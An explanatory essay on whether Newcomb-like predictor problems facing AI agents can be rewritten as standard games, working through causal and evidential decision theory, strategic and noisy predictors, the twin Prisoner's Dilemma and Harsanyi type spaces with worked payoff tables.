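# Can predictor problems for AI agents be recast as ordinary games between players?

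## What a predictor problem is and what a recasting must preserve

In a predictor problem, part of the environment depends on the agent's choice in some way other than through the effects of the act. Usually, someone has predicted what the agent will do and set the payoffs accordingly. Philosophers also call these Newcomb-like problems, after the physicist William Newcomb, who thought of the first one. Recasting a predictor problem means rewriting it as a game with stated players, moves, information and payoffs. Standard game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what several people choose) assumes there is none of the dependence that makes these problems odd, even though it looks like the obvious tool for a problem with an agent and a predictor. A recasting has to restore that dependence somehow, and may change the problem in doing so.

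### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this and has good evidence that the predictor is reliable. Nozick (1969) put the problem into print in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, where the predictor was a being from another planet with a long record of correct forecasts and no known mistakes.

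| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument for taking both boxes compares the payoffs within each column. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing the agent does now can change that. In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent should take both.

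The expected-value argument assumes that the predictor's accuracy, *R*, is the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Someone who takes one box finds the million with probability *R*, for an expected *R* × $1,000,000. Someone who takes both gets $1,000 for certain, plus the million if the predictor was wrong, for an expected $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000. The first sum is larger when *R* is above 0.5005. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives this derivation and notes that the threshold depends little on the size of the prize, since an accuracy above 0.55 would be enough even if the opaque box held only ten times as much as the transparent one.

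The two arguments therefore conflict even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, but Neal thinks he was wrong. The expected value of one-boxing is $600,000 against $401,000 for two-boxing at 0.6, and $900,000 against $101,000 at 0.9, with the advantage growing steadily in between.

In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column to Nozick, who had read the readers' letters about an earlier column on the puzzle. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve it, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and 13 held that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent. Many one-boxers argued that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem they are not independent, and the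 dominance disappears if the columns of the payoff table are relabelled "predictor is right" and "predictor is wrong".

Nozick's original essay had set out this position and then rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a hereditary disease whose gene also inclines its carriers towards scholarship, but T did not have the gene. The man would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a baseball player. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should choose baseball because choosing academia would be evidence that he will die young. The choice changes the man's estimate of who his father was, but not who his father was. Nozick concluded that what matters for dominance is whether the act influences the state.

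He also warned that a parallel case with a clear answer does not settle the hard case, because whatever makes one clear and the other puzzling may also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who recasts a problem therefore has to show that the difference in clarity does not come from something that justifies different decisions.

### Evidential, causal and ex ante reasoning

The two arguments rest on two general theories, given here in the notation of *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026). Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act it would most like to learn it had chosen. This is the act *a* with the highest E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the expected utility among cases where the agent does *a*. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected effects. This is the act with the highest E(*U*(*a*)), where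 *U*(*a*) is the utility that would result if an outside intervention set the act to *a*.

In Nozick's career example, men who become academics die young more often, so on a simple reading EDT recommends baseball, while CDT recommends the career the man prefers. In Newcomb's problem, let *q* be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. CDT values one-boxing at *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, regardless of *q* or *R*.

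Such a problem doesn't strictly need a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes two isolated prisoners who think exactly alike and must each decide whether to cooperate. Cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too, but it doesn't cause the twin to do so, so EDT and CDT recommend different choices, as they do in Newcomb's problem.

One can also judge a policy instead of an act. A policy is a rule for choosing, possibly a random one. The ex ante optimal policy has the highest expected payoff as judged before the problem begins, taking into account how others' behaviour varies with the policy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the example of a predictor that is right 75% of the time. One-boxing has an expected payoff of $750,000 and two-boxing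 has one of $251,000, so one-boxing is the ex ante optimal policy.

The phrase "counting how others' behaviour varies" is meant evidentially. Suppose the predictor works from a DNA sample it took at the agent's birth. Cooper and colleagues point out that a CDT agent making plans at any later age will still choose to take both boxes, since no plan alters the sample. If the predictor will instead examine the agent next week, the same agent has a causal reason to become a one-boxer today. Defenders of CDT accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still irrational to one-box once the money is in place. Functional and updateless decision theory, two newer proposals, do not separate the rationality of the disposition from the rationality of the act in this way.

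### Why AI agents make the problem concrete

For decades a common reply was that nobody will ever face such a choice. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who has defended EDT at length, called Newcomb's problem science fiction. Neal partly disagrees. He argues that a predictor could do moderately well with people today by sorting them into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and forecasting whatever most people in the category do. He thinks near-perfect forecasts would require simulating a person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology.

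With a computer program, that kind of simulation is routine. An operator copies the agent's code, gives the copy the same text that the agent will later receive, notes whether the copy takes one box or two, fills the opaque box to match, and then starts the real run. If the program uses no randomness and the inputs really are identical, the forecast is right every time. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, list what sets AI agents apart in this respect, and each item on their list corresponds to a familiar puzzle:

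- An operator can run many copies of one agent, which produces the twin Prisoner's Dilemma with exact twins.
- Someone with the code can observe the agent in a simulated environment, which produces a Newcomb predictor.
- An operator can erase the agent's memory, so that it meets the same decision again without knowing it.
- Another agent can read the source code before deciding how to act.

Kovarik and colleagues use "AI agent" to mean anything from a Python script to a large language model or some future system. A language model's output depends on its architecture, weights, prompt and sampling settings, and usually on random draws. A predictor that knows everything except the draws can work out how likely each act is but cannot know which one will occur. Its forecast therefore depends on the agent's policy, so the definition of a predictor problem has to cover dependence on a policy as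 well as on a single choice.

Agents can also resemble each other only partially. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own? (2026)* measures the similarity of two models by how often they give the same answers to multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, including a Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies. Two models answering at random would match about 34% of the time.

A scenario that someone can program is coherent, which settles one of the two standard worries about these puzzles. The other is that human intuitions about them mislead. As Kovarik and colleagues admit, they still may, because no human has lived through anything like these scenarios. That is a good reason to want a formal game in place of an intuition.

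### What an ordinary game holds fixed

A game in normal form (or strategic form) consists of a list of players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) opens with a small example. Ann chooses up or down while Bob chooses left or right. Both get 1 for up-left or down-right, and 0 otherwise.

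When everyone moves at once, a strategy is just an action, but when players take turns, it is a complete plan, with an action for every point at which the player might have to move. Suppose Ann goes up or down, and then Bob goes left or right. If Bob sees Ann's choice before he moves, he has four strategies, such as "left if she went up, right if she went down". If he doesn't see it, he has only two. Game theorists represent what he doesn't know with information sets. *Imperfect Information Extensive Form*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, defines an information set as a group of one player's decision points that the player cannot tell apart. When Bob can't see Ann's choice, his two decision points are in the same information set, so his plan must give the same action at both.

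One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Defection dominates because it yields 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ann and Bob's coordination game has three: up-left, down-right, and a mixed equilibrium in which each player randomises evenly.

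The key assumption behind "switching alone" is that a player in an ordinary game who considers changing strategy takes the other players' strategies as fixed. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes such players as "opaque" to one another.

The case for playing a dominant strategy assumes that each player believes the others' choices do not depend on her own. Suppose instead that Ann believes Bob will match her choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whichever it is. She then compares a payoff of 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperation may be rational for her even though defection dominates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents this as a limit on the usual theorem, which says that no belief about the others can make a strictly dominated strategy a best response. The theorem holds only under the same assumption.

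The assumption fixes strategies, not actions. If Bob can see Ann's move, his strategy "do what she did" stays the same while his action changes with hers. So dependence can enter an ordinary game if someone observes something. It can also enter if the predictor's model of the agent counts as another move by the agent, because a change in the agent's strategy then changes both moves. An ordinary game does not allow Bob's whole strategy to change because Ann's did, with no observation linking the two.

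### Three tests for a recasting

Robert Heppe proposed one of the earliest recastings in a letter to Gardner, writing that Newcomb's situation "is isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". In Heppe's game, the agent takes one box or two while the predictor watches, then receives $1,000,000 for taking one or $1,000 for taking both. Everyone takes one box in this game, including people who would take both in Newcomb's problem. The game is a useful test case for three questions that any recasting must answer.

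A recasting must keep the probabilities and payoffs of the original. Heppe's version keeps the dollar amounts but makes the predictor infallible, which is easy to fix, for instance by letting the predictor misread the agent's move one time in ten. But a recasting with the right overall accuracy can still fail to preserve the problem, because the accuracy must also hold for this particular agent, given everything the agent knows. Neal illustrates this with a story by the philosopher Christopher Viger and two co-authors, in which an oracle is right 99% of the time. The oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can deduce that the opaque box is empty before she has decided anything. The oracle's 99% accuracy across all contestants therefore gives her no reason to expect a million if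 she takes one box.

*Does it recommend a definite choice?* Heppe's game does, but many games don't. Ann and Bob's coordination game has three equilibria and no rule for picking among them. Matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, has no equilibrium unless the players randomise. Applying CDT to policies leads to the same problem. Cooper and colleagues note that a problem may have several ratifiable policies or none, where a policy is ratifiable if an agent who expects to follow it sees no causal gain in departing from it at any single decision. If a recast Newcomb problem has one equilibrium in which the agent takes one box and another in which the agent takes both, the recasting doesn't settle the disagreement over which to choose.

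A recasting must describe the situation as the agent sees it when choosing, and Heppe's game does not. His agent acts before the opaque box is filled, whereas in Newcomb's problem the contents are already settled when the agent chooses. A two-boxer can therefore accept all of Heppe's analysis and reply that it concerns a different choice. Timing also mattered to several of Gardner's other correspondents, who would try to settle on one box if the predictor made its forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, but would take both if it had made the forecast before.

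Cooper and colleagues distinguish evaluating a policy from outside, by considering the whole scenario, from evaluating an act from within, based on beliefs about where in the scenario one is. A recasting that works only from outside can show a designer which agent to build, but it doesn't give the agent facing the boxes a reason to choose one way or the other. An AI agent may also be uncertain where in the scenario it is. If the predictor forecasts by running the agent's code, the agent's current run may be the forecast, in which case the box has not been filled yet.

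## Making the predictor a player with payoffs and a turn to move

Heppe's game has only one real player, because the rules dictate what goes into the opaque box. The predictor becomes a player once it can choose whether to fill the box and has a payoff that rewards choosing well. The simplest such payoff is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The agent's best choice then depends on who moves first and how much of that move the other player sees.

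### Moving at the same time or in turn

Suppose first that neither player sees the other's move. Each cell below gives the agent's dollars and then the predictor's payoff.

| | Predict one-boxing (fill the box) | Predict two-boxing (leave it empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000; 1 | $0; 0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000; 0 | $1,000; 1 |

Taking both boxes strictly dominates taking one, so the agent takes both in any Nash equilibrium, and the predictor's best reply is to leave the opaque box empty. This is the only equilibrium, even if the players can randomise. The agent gets $1,000 and the predictor is always right. The result is the same whether or not the predictor moves first, as it does in Newcomb's story, because an agent who can't see into the box has the same information in both cases.

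Now suppose the predictor watches the agent choose before deciding whether to fill the opaque box. Backward induction solves this game from the last move to the first. The predictor moves last, and it earns 1 by filling the box if the agent took only that box, or by leaving it empty if the agent took both. The agent can work this out, so it expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, and it takes one.

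This second game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the predictor plans to leave the opaque box empty whatever it sees, and the agent therefore takes both boxes. Neither can gain by switching alone. But if the predictor saw the agent take only the opaque box, it would have no reason to carry out its threat, since it would earn more by filling that box. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' plans remain an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played on its own.

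The predictor's payoff matters too. A predictor that wanted to keep its money would leave the box empty in both games and would have no use for a prediction.

### A predictor with an imperfect view

Neither game has a predictor like Newcomb's, which is reliable but fallible and does not see the choice itself. One compromise is to have the agent choose first, then give the predictor a signal of the choice that is right with probability 0.9. One might expect the agent to take one box, since the signal is nearly as good as seeing the choice.

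The only equilibrium without randomising is the one in which the agent takes both boxes. If the agent were certain to take one box, the predictor would treat a "both boxes" signal as an error and fill the box anyway. The agent could then take both boxes and collect $1,001,000, so one-boxing for certain is not an equilibrium. If the agent is certain to take both, the predictor leaves the box empty whatever the signal, and the agent would get $1,000 less by taking only one.

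Economists know this result from the study of commitment. A firm that sets its output before its rival can gain by committing to a large quantity, if the rival sees it. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in what the second mover sees eliminates the first mover's advantage. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) replied that this holds only if one excludes mixed equilibria, in which the players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation.

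The same is true of the Newcomb game. Let *x* be the probability that the agent takes one box. After a "one box" signal, the predictor compares 0.9*x*, the chance that the agent takes one box and the signal is correct, with 0.1(1 − *x*), the chance that the agent takes both and the signal is wrong. It fills the box if *x* is above 0.1, leaves it empty if *x* is below 0.1, and is indifferent at 0.1. After a "both boxes" signal, the threshold is 0.9.

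The agent will randomise only if both choices have the same expected payoff. Let *f* be the probability that the predictor fills the box after a "one box" signal and *g* the probability that it does so after a "both boxes" signal. A one-boxer finds the million with probability 0.9*f* + 0.1*g*, and a two-boxer with probability 0.1*f* + 0.9*g*. The difference, 0.8(*f* − *g*), multiplied by $1,000,000 must equal the $1,000 in the transparent box, so *f* − *g* = 0.00125.

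If *x* were strictly between 0.1 and 0.9, the predictor would always follow its signal, so *f* − *g* would be 1 and the agent would strictly prefer one box. That leaves *x* = 0.1, where the predictor never fills the box after a "both boxes" signal, and *x* = 0.9, where it always fills the box after a "one box" signal. Together with the pure equilibrium, these give three equilibria.

| Chance that the agent takes one box | Box filled after "one box" signal | Box filled after "both boxes" signal | Agent's expected payoff | Predictor's accuracy |
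|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | $1,000 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.125% of the time | never | $1,125 | 90% |
| 0.9 | always | 99.875% of the time | $999,875 | 90% |

For a signal of accuracy *R*, the required difference between *f* and *g* is 0.001/(2*R* − 1). A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so the mixed equilibria exist only if *R* is at least 0.5005. EDT starts to recommend one box at the same threshold. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, found that in Bagwell's example the equilibrium with a high probability of commitment exists only if the signal's accuracy is at least 0.75. The threshold is higher there because the first mover's temptation is half as large as the gain from a favourable response, while in Newcomb's problem it is a thousandth as large.

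The agent's payoff varies by a factor of almost a thousand across the three equilibria, so it matters which one the players reach. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one with a high probability of commitment. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this by having students play a game like Bagwell's for money, with a new partner each round. With 1% noise, the number of first movers who committed rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 of 20 to 14 of 20, and in a separate ten-round session from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11.

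The second movers in these experiments mostly acted as if the signal were accurate. Across the noisy games, only 7.5% of those who received the signal of a commitment responded as if there had been none. Too few received the other signal to show whether they randomised as the mixed equilibrium requires. So the experiments are good evidence against the pure equilibrium as a description of experienced players, and weaker evidence for the mixed one. Theoretical models of learning don't all favour commitment. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, applied a range of evolutionary and learning dynamics to Bagwell's example and often arrived at the equilibrium without commitment.

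A cost of looking, like noise, can make a predictor stop looking. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that, in many standard market games, even a small cost of observing the first mover's action eliminates the value of commitment. A Newcomb predictor with such a cost would likewise not look if it were sure of the answer. Here too, though, randomising can prevent this loss. If an accurate look costs the predictor 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which the agent takes one box 99% of the time and the predictor looks once in a thousand rounds, filling the box without looking in the rest.

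### Why a strategic predictor loses the correlation

The equilibrium worth $999,875 does not preserve the probabilities of Newcomb's problem, although it seems to favor one-boxers. In it, a one-boxer finds the million 99.99% of the time and a two-boxer finds it 99.89% of the time. If the predictor were right 90% of the time about each kind of agent, those figures would be 90% and 10%. The predictor in the game is right 90% of the time overall, but nearly all of that accuracy comes from filling the box for almost everyone when nine in ten agents take one box.

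The same thing happens with other numbers. An agent randomises only if it is indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing, so its chances of finding the million under each choice can differ by only 0.001, however good the signal is. The predictor is rewarded for being right, not for telling one-boxers from two-boxers, so if nearly everyone makes the same choice, it can score well by guessing that choice.

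Suppose instead that the predictor is a machine that fills the box whenever the signal is "one box" and leaves it empty otherwise, regardless of what it would be sensible to infer about the agent. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, as in the evidential calculation for an accuracy of 0.9, so the agent takes one box with certainty. One-boxing is also rational under CDT, because in this game the agent chooses first and the choice has a causal effect on the signal.

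The machine is right 90% of the time against such an agent, while a machine that always filled the box would be right every time. A predictor with the payoffs above would therefore abandon the rule unless something bound it to follow the signal. To keep Newcomb's probabilities, we have to remove the predictor's choice again and treat the predictor as part of the rules. This is already the natural way to describe an operator who runs a copy of a program and fills the box to match.

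But in the mechanical version, as in Heppe's game, the agent acts before anyone fills the box, so a two-boxer can still reply that this is a different choice from the one in Newcomb's problem.

### An agent unsure of the order of moves

In *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, Weber (2016) builds a game in which the agent is unsure whether the predictor's move is final. The predictor starts by putting either nothing or $1,000,000 in the opaque box. The agent then chooses without seeing the contents, and believes with probability *p* that the predictor can still observe the choice and change the contents. The predictor's payoff is −1 if the final contents don't match the choice and 0 if they do. If it sees the agent randomising, it leaves the box empty, as Nozick stipulated.

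Backward induction again solves the game. A predictor that gets a second move will fill the box for a one-boxer and empty it for a two-boxer. If the amount first placed in the box is *m*, the agent expects (1 − *p*)*m* + *p* × $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 + (1 − *p*)*m* from taking both. The terms in *m* cancel, so taking one box is at least as good whenever *p* is at least 0.001. Weber assumes that the predictor knows *p*, so it can work out what the agent will do and put the right amount in the box at the start. Its prediction is therefore always correct in equilibrium.

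The predictor's accuracy is thus a result of Weber's game, not an assumption. He criticises earlier game-theoretic treatments, by Bar-Hillel and Margalit in 1972 and Brams in 1975, for stipulating a probability of correct prediction that was generally inconsistent with the equilibrium they proposed. The same criticism applies to stipulating 90% accuracy in the simultaneous-move game, where the predictor is always right in equilibrium. Weber needs to assume only that the predictor prefers being right.

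The threshold of 0.001 depends on the agent valuing money in proportion to its amount. A risk-averse agent has two thresholds, one for when the box starts empty and one for when it starts full, but there is still a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium with perfect prediction. For a risk-seeking agent, the extra $1,000 is worth more on top of a million than by itself. When *p* is in a middle range, this agent would take both boxes if the opaque one started full and only one if it started empty. The predictor is then like the losing player in matching pennies, and no fixed first move lets it predict perfectly without an empty threat.

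Weber's predictor is perfectly accurate only about what the agent actually does in equilibrium. When *p* = 0.01, the predictor fills the box at the start, and the agent takes only that box. An agent who took both instead would still find the million 99% of the time, for an expected $991,000. The same problem arises in Weber's own illustration, where agents' values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A predictor that assumes everyone will take one box is then right 99.9% of the time, which matches its record in the usual story. But it is wrong about almost every two-boxer, and a contestant who knew that would have no evidential reason to leave the $1,000.

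Newcomb's problem as usually told also sets *p* to zero, since nobody can change the contents after the choice. The best choice in Weber's game is then to take both boxes. The game better explains why a person might sensibly take one box in practice, since with stakes of a thousand to one, even a very small suspicion that the predictor is cheating is enough to justify it.

### The other prisoner as predictor

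A predictor might also have a stake unrelated to being right. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, describes two separated prisoners, each of whom can take or leave $1,000 in a transparent box. Each gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves the thousand. If both leave it, each gets $1,000,000, and if both take it, each gets $1,000. If only one takes it, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each prisoner's payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem.

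Lewis turns Newcomb's problem into the Prisoner's Dilemma by removing details he considers inessential. In Newcomb's problem, the agent gets the million if and only if someone predicts that he will leave the thousand. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the agent can't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, because the million can instead depend on a process that could support one, such as whether a replica of the agent takes the thousand when put in the same position. The replica can be a poor one, because the two kinds of reasoning conflict whenever the average reliability is above 0.5005. The other prisoner, who is in the same predicament, is the most readily available replica of this kind.

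Lewis concludes that anyone who takes one box because of the predictor's reliability should also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner. He himself would take the thousand in both cases. He grants that two prisoners may be too unlike each other, or too inclined to choose at random, to reach the threshold. In that case, everyone agrees on taking the thousand, though Lewis would still call it a version of Newcomb's problem. Neal disputes the analogy and compares the Prisoner's Dilemma to a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction is not about the individual agent.

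Lewis's game is no more favourable to one-boxing than the simultaneous-move matrix. Taking the thousand is dominant for each prisoner, and the only equilibrium leaves both with $1,000. The similarity between the prisoners, which was supposed to make each a predictor of the other, is not in the payoff table. A player who holds the other's strategy fixed is already ignoring that similarity.

Schmidt-Petri, in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2004, online 2022), builds on Lewis's equation of the two problems to explain why both answers seem right. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma the players should defect, which corresponds to taking both boxes. If they meet an indefinite number of times, cooperating can be the better choice, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. Nozick describes a predictor with a long record but, on this account, doesn't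 specify whether the players meet once or many times. In either case they have the same incentives and so tend to act alike, which would explain the correct predictions without supernatural powers.

Suppose each player leaves the thousand as long as the other has always done so, and takes it in every round after any defection. With these stakes, cooperation is then an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 0.001. But defecting in every round is still an equilibrium too, so repetition can support one-boxing but doesn't show that the agent should do it. Repetition also gives the agent a reason to influence later predictions, which the original problem excludes. Neal makes this explicit by requiring that participants care only about the money from a single episode and have no wish to influence what anyone will predict about them later. The predictor's long record in Nozick's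 story can also come from other people's choices, and an agent who plays only once has no future cooperation to lose.

### Two games, or one problem with a hidden link

Wolpert and Benford (2018), in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree because they have different games in mind. They call the one-boxer "Fearful" and the two-boxer "Realist". In Fearful's game, the agent sets the probabilities of its choice, and the predictor's algorithm fixes the probability of each guess given each choice. If the algorithm is accurate, taking one box is the best choice. In Realist's game, the agent sets the probabilities of its choice and the predictor independently sets those of its guess, so taking both boxes is better whatever the predictor does.

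Nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the algorithm is right with probability 0.9 whichever choice the agent makes. It then guesses "one box" with probability 0.9 when the agent takes one box and 0.1 when the agent takes both. If choice and guess were independent, these two probabilities would be equal, so the games conflict unless the agent always makes the same choice. The conflict arises at nearly any level of accuracy, so Wolpert and Benford consider the usual emphasis on a perfect predictor a distraction. They conclude that Newcomb's question is badly posed until someone specifies the game, and that each game has one correct answer.

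Wolpert and Benford also point out that the argument doesn't involve time, so it applies equally to a predictor that makes its "prediction" after the choice. In that case, Fearful believes the predictor can observe the choice, and Realist believes he can hide it. These beliefs correspond to the games with and without observation at the start of this section. They acknowledge that a conventional game can represent Fearful's reasoning only if the agent moves first and the predictor sees the move, which contradicts the story.

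Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. Two-boxers can accept that skill and believe that choice and prediction are correlated, while also believing that the choice has no effect on the prediction. CDT weighs each act using the agent's unconditional probability that the box is full, which doesn't require assuming that choice and prediction are independent.

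Neal is right about what two-boxers believe. Wolpert and Benford use only two variables, so they can represent a correlation only by making one depend on the other. A third variable, some trait of the agent, could influence both the choice and the examination used to make the prediction. The choice and the prediction could then match 90% of the time without either affecting the other. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes.

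Their argument does, however, show a limit of the games considered so far. When two players choose independently and neither observes the other, their moves are uncorrelated, so such a game can't contain a skilled predictor. To include one without letting the agent move first, the game needs an earlier chance move that determines what the agent is like and what the predictor learns about it. Game theorists call this a game with correlated types.

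## Adding types and beliefs about beliefs

The economist John Harsanyi introduced games with types in 1967 for players who may not know one another's payoffs, options or information. His method links what the agent is like to what the predictor learns. It also lets a modeler write down what the agent believes about the predictor's beliefs, which the games in the previous section left implicit.

### How a type generates a belief hierarchy

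Ann's best choice may depend on what Bob will do, and his on what he thinks she will do. She therefore needs a belief about his belief, a belief about his belief about hers, and so on without end. This list is her belief hierarchy. Harsanyi avoided writing it out by giving each player a type, which is a full description of what the player privately knows and believes. *The bayesian formulation of incomplete information* (Heifetz, 1993) defines a type as a belief about nature and the other players' types. Although this definition looks circular, it determines a player's beliefs at every level, because each type comes with probabilities for the other players' types, and each of those types comes with probabilities of its own.

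The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that fits Ann and Bob's coordination game, where both get 1 for up-left or down-right. Ann has one type and Bob has two, which we can call confident and doubtful. Confident Bob is certain that Ann will go up, while doubtful Bob thinks the chance is only 20%. Ann's probabilities for Bob's type and choice are as follows.

| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
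|---|---|---|
| Bob is confident | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bob is doubtful | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Ann's first-order belief is that Bob will go left with probability 0.9, so she should go up. Her second-order belief is that Bob is equally likely to be certain she will go up or to think it improbable. If he thinks it improbable, he would do better to go right, but Ann gives a probability of 0.4 to his thinking it improbable and going left anyway, against his own beliefs. A type space (a list of types with their beliefs) allows this because it doesn't require anyone to be rational. To judge whether Bob is rational, Ann needs to know which of his choices goes with which of his beliefs, so her second-order belief covers his choices and beliefs together.

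Types can fully replace hierarchies only if every hierarchy has a type. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, proved that Harsanyi's infinite hierarchies themselves form a game of his kind, and that a game with finitely many states can approximate any such game. The result is a universal type space that contains every other. The levels of a hierarchy only have to be consistent, so that Ann's second-order belief implies the same odds on Bob's choice as her first-order belief. However elaborate an agent's beliefs about a predictor are, some type therefore has exactly those beliefs. If types fail to support one-boxing, the reason is not that they leave out higher levels of belief.

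This guarantee covers beliefs expressed as probabilities. Models of knowledge have no universal structure, and Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found a paradox for another kind of belief. Bob's assumption is his strongest belief, the one that implies all his others. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, she is aware of believing it, so she must think his assumption is right. If she doesn't, she is aware of that too, so she must think his assumption is wrong. Brandenburger and Keisler used this argument to prove that no model can contain every assumption that its own logical language can express. The paradox doesn't affect Newcomb's problem, which needs only probabilities.

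### What common belief in rationality implies

In this literature, a player is rational if her strategy maximises her expected payoff given her first-order belief. There is common belief in rationality if everyone is certain that everyone is rational, everyone is certain that everyone is certain of it, and so on at every level. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) and Tan and Werlang (1988) worked out what common belief in rationality implies. Suppose Ann picks a row and Bob picks a column in a game, with Ann's payoff listed first in each cell.

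| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Left always gives Bob a higher payoff than right, so he never plays right if he is rational. Ann would choose bottom only if she thought Bob might play right, so she rules out bottom if she believes he is rational. None of the remaining strategies is strictly dominated, so the elimination stops, leaving top and middle for Ann and left and centre for Bob.

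By the theorem, rational players with common belief in rationality always play strategies that survive this repeated elimination. Conversely, every game has a type space in which exactly the surviving strategies are consistent with those assumptions. In two-player games, the surviving strategies are the rationalizable strategies, which Bernheim and Pearce introduced independently in 1984. They need not form a Nash equilibrium. For example, Ann may choose top because she expects Bob to choose left, while Bob chooses centre because he expects Ann to choose middle. Both are rational, but their expectations are wrong, and each gets a payoff of 1.

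In the simultaneous-move version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is strictly dominated, so it is eliminated in the first round. Filling the box is eliminated in the second, because a predictor who believes the agent is rational expects it to take both boxes. Higher-order beliefs therefore matter very little. An agent could still take both boxes hoping to find the million, but only if it thinks the predictor doubts its rationality and expects it to take one box.

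### A type space with Newcomb's record

The theorem doesn't cover the predictor's skill, so we add it here. Suppose a developer has trained two versions of an agent, Solo and Duo. Solo agents have so far always taken one box, and Duo agents have always taken both. Chance selects one of the two versions with equal probability. The predictor can't see the agent's choice, but it can read a label that names the right version 90% of the time. It fills the box if the label is "Solo".

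This reproduces Newcomb's probabilities. The predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, so one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. The predictor also has no reason to abandon its rule, because one-boxing is 90% likely given a "Solo" label. The strategic predictor in the previous section could not achieve this, because its signal was about a choice rather than a type.

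The agent knows which version it is, and the label was in place before it began deliberating. Its expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Chance that the box is full | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Duo | 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Each version gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. The case for one-boxing rests on comparing the $900,000 in the top row with the $101,000 in the bottom row, but no agent can move from one row to the other. A Solo agent that takes both boxes is still a Solo agent, with the same label and the same 90% chance of a full box. Choice and prediction are correlated only because both depend on the agent's type.

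If Solo agents are rational, they will therefore stop taking one box. A predictor whose goal is accuracy will respond by leaving the box empty whatever the label, so everyone gets $1,000. A predictor that kept following the label would still fill the box for most Solo agents, who would average $901,000, but it would be right only half the time. In both cases, the record that made the problem interesting disappears.

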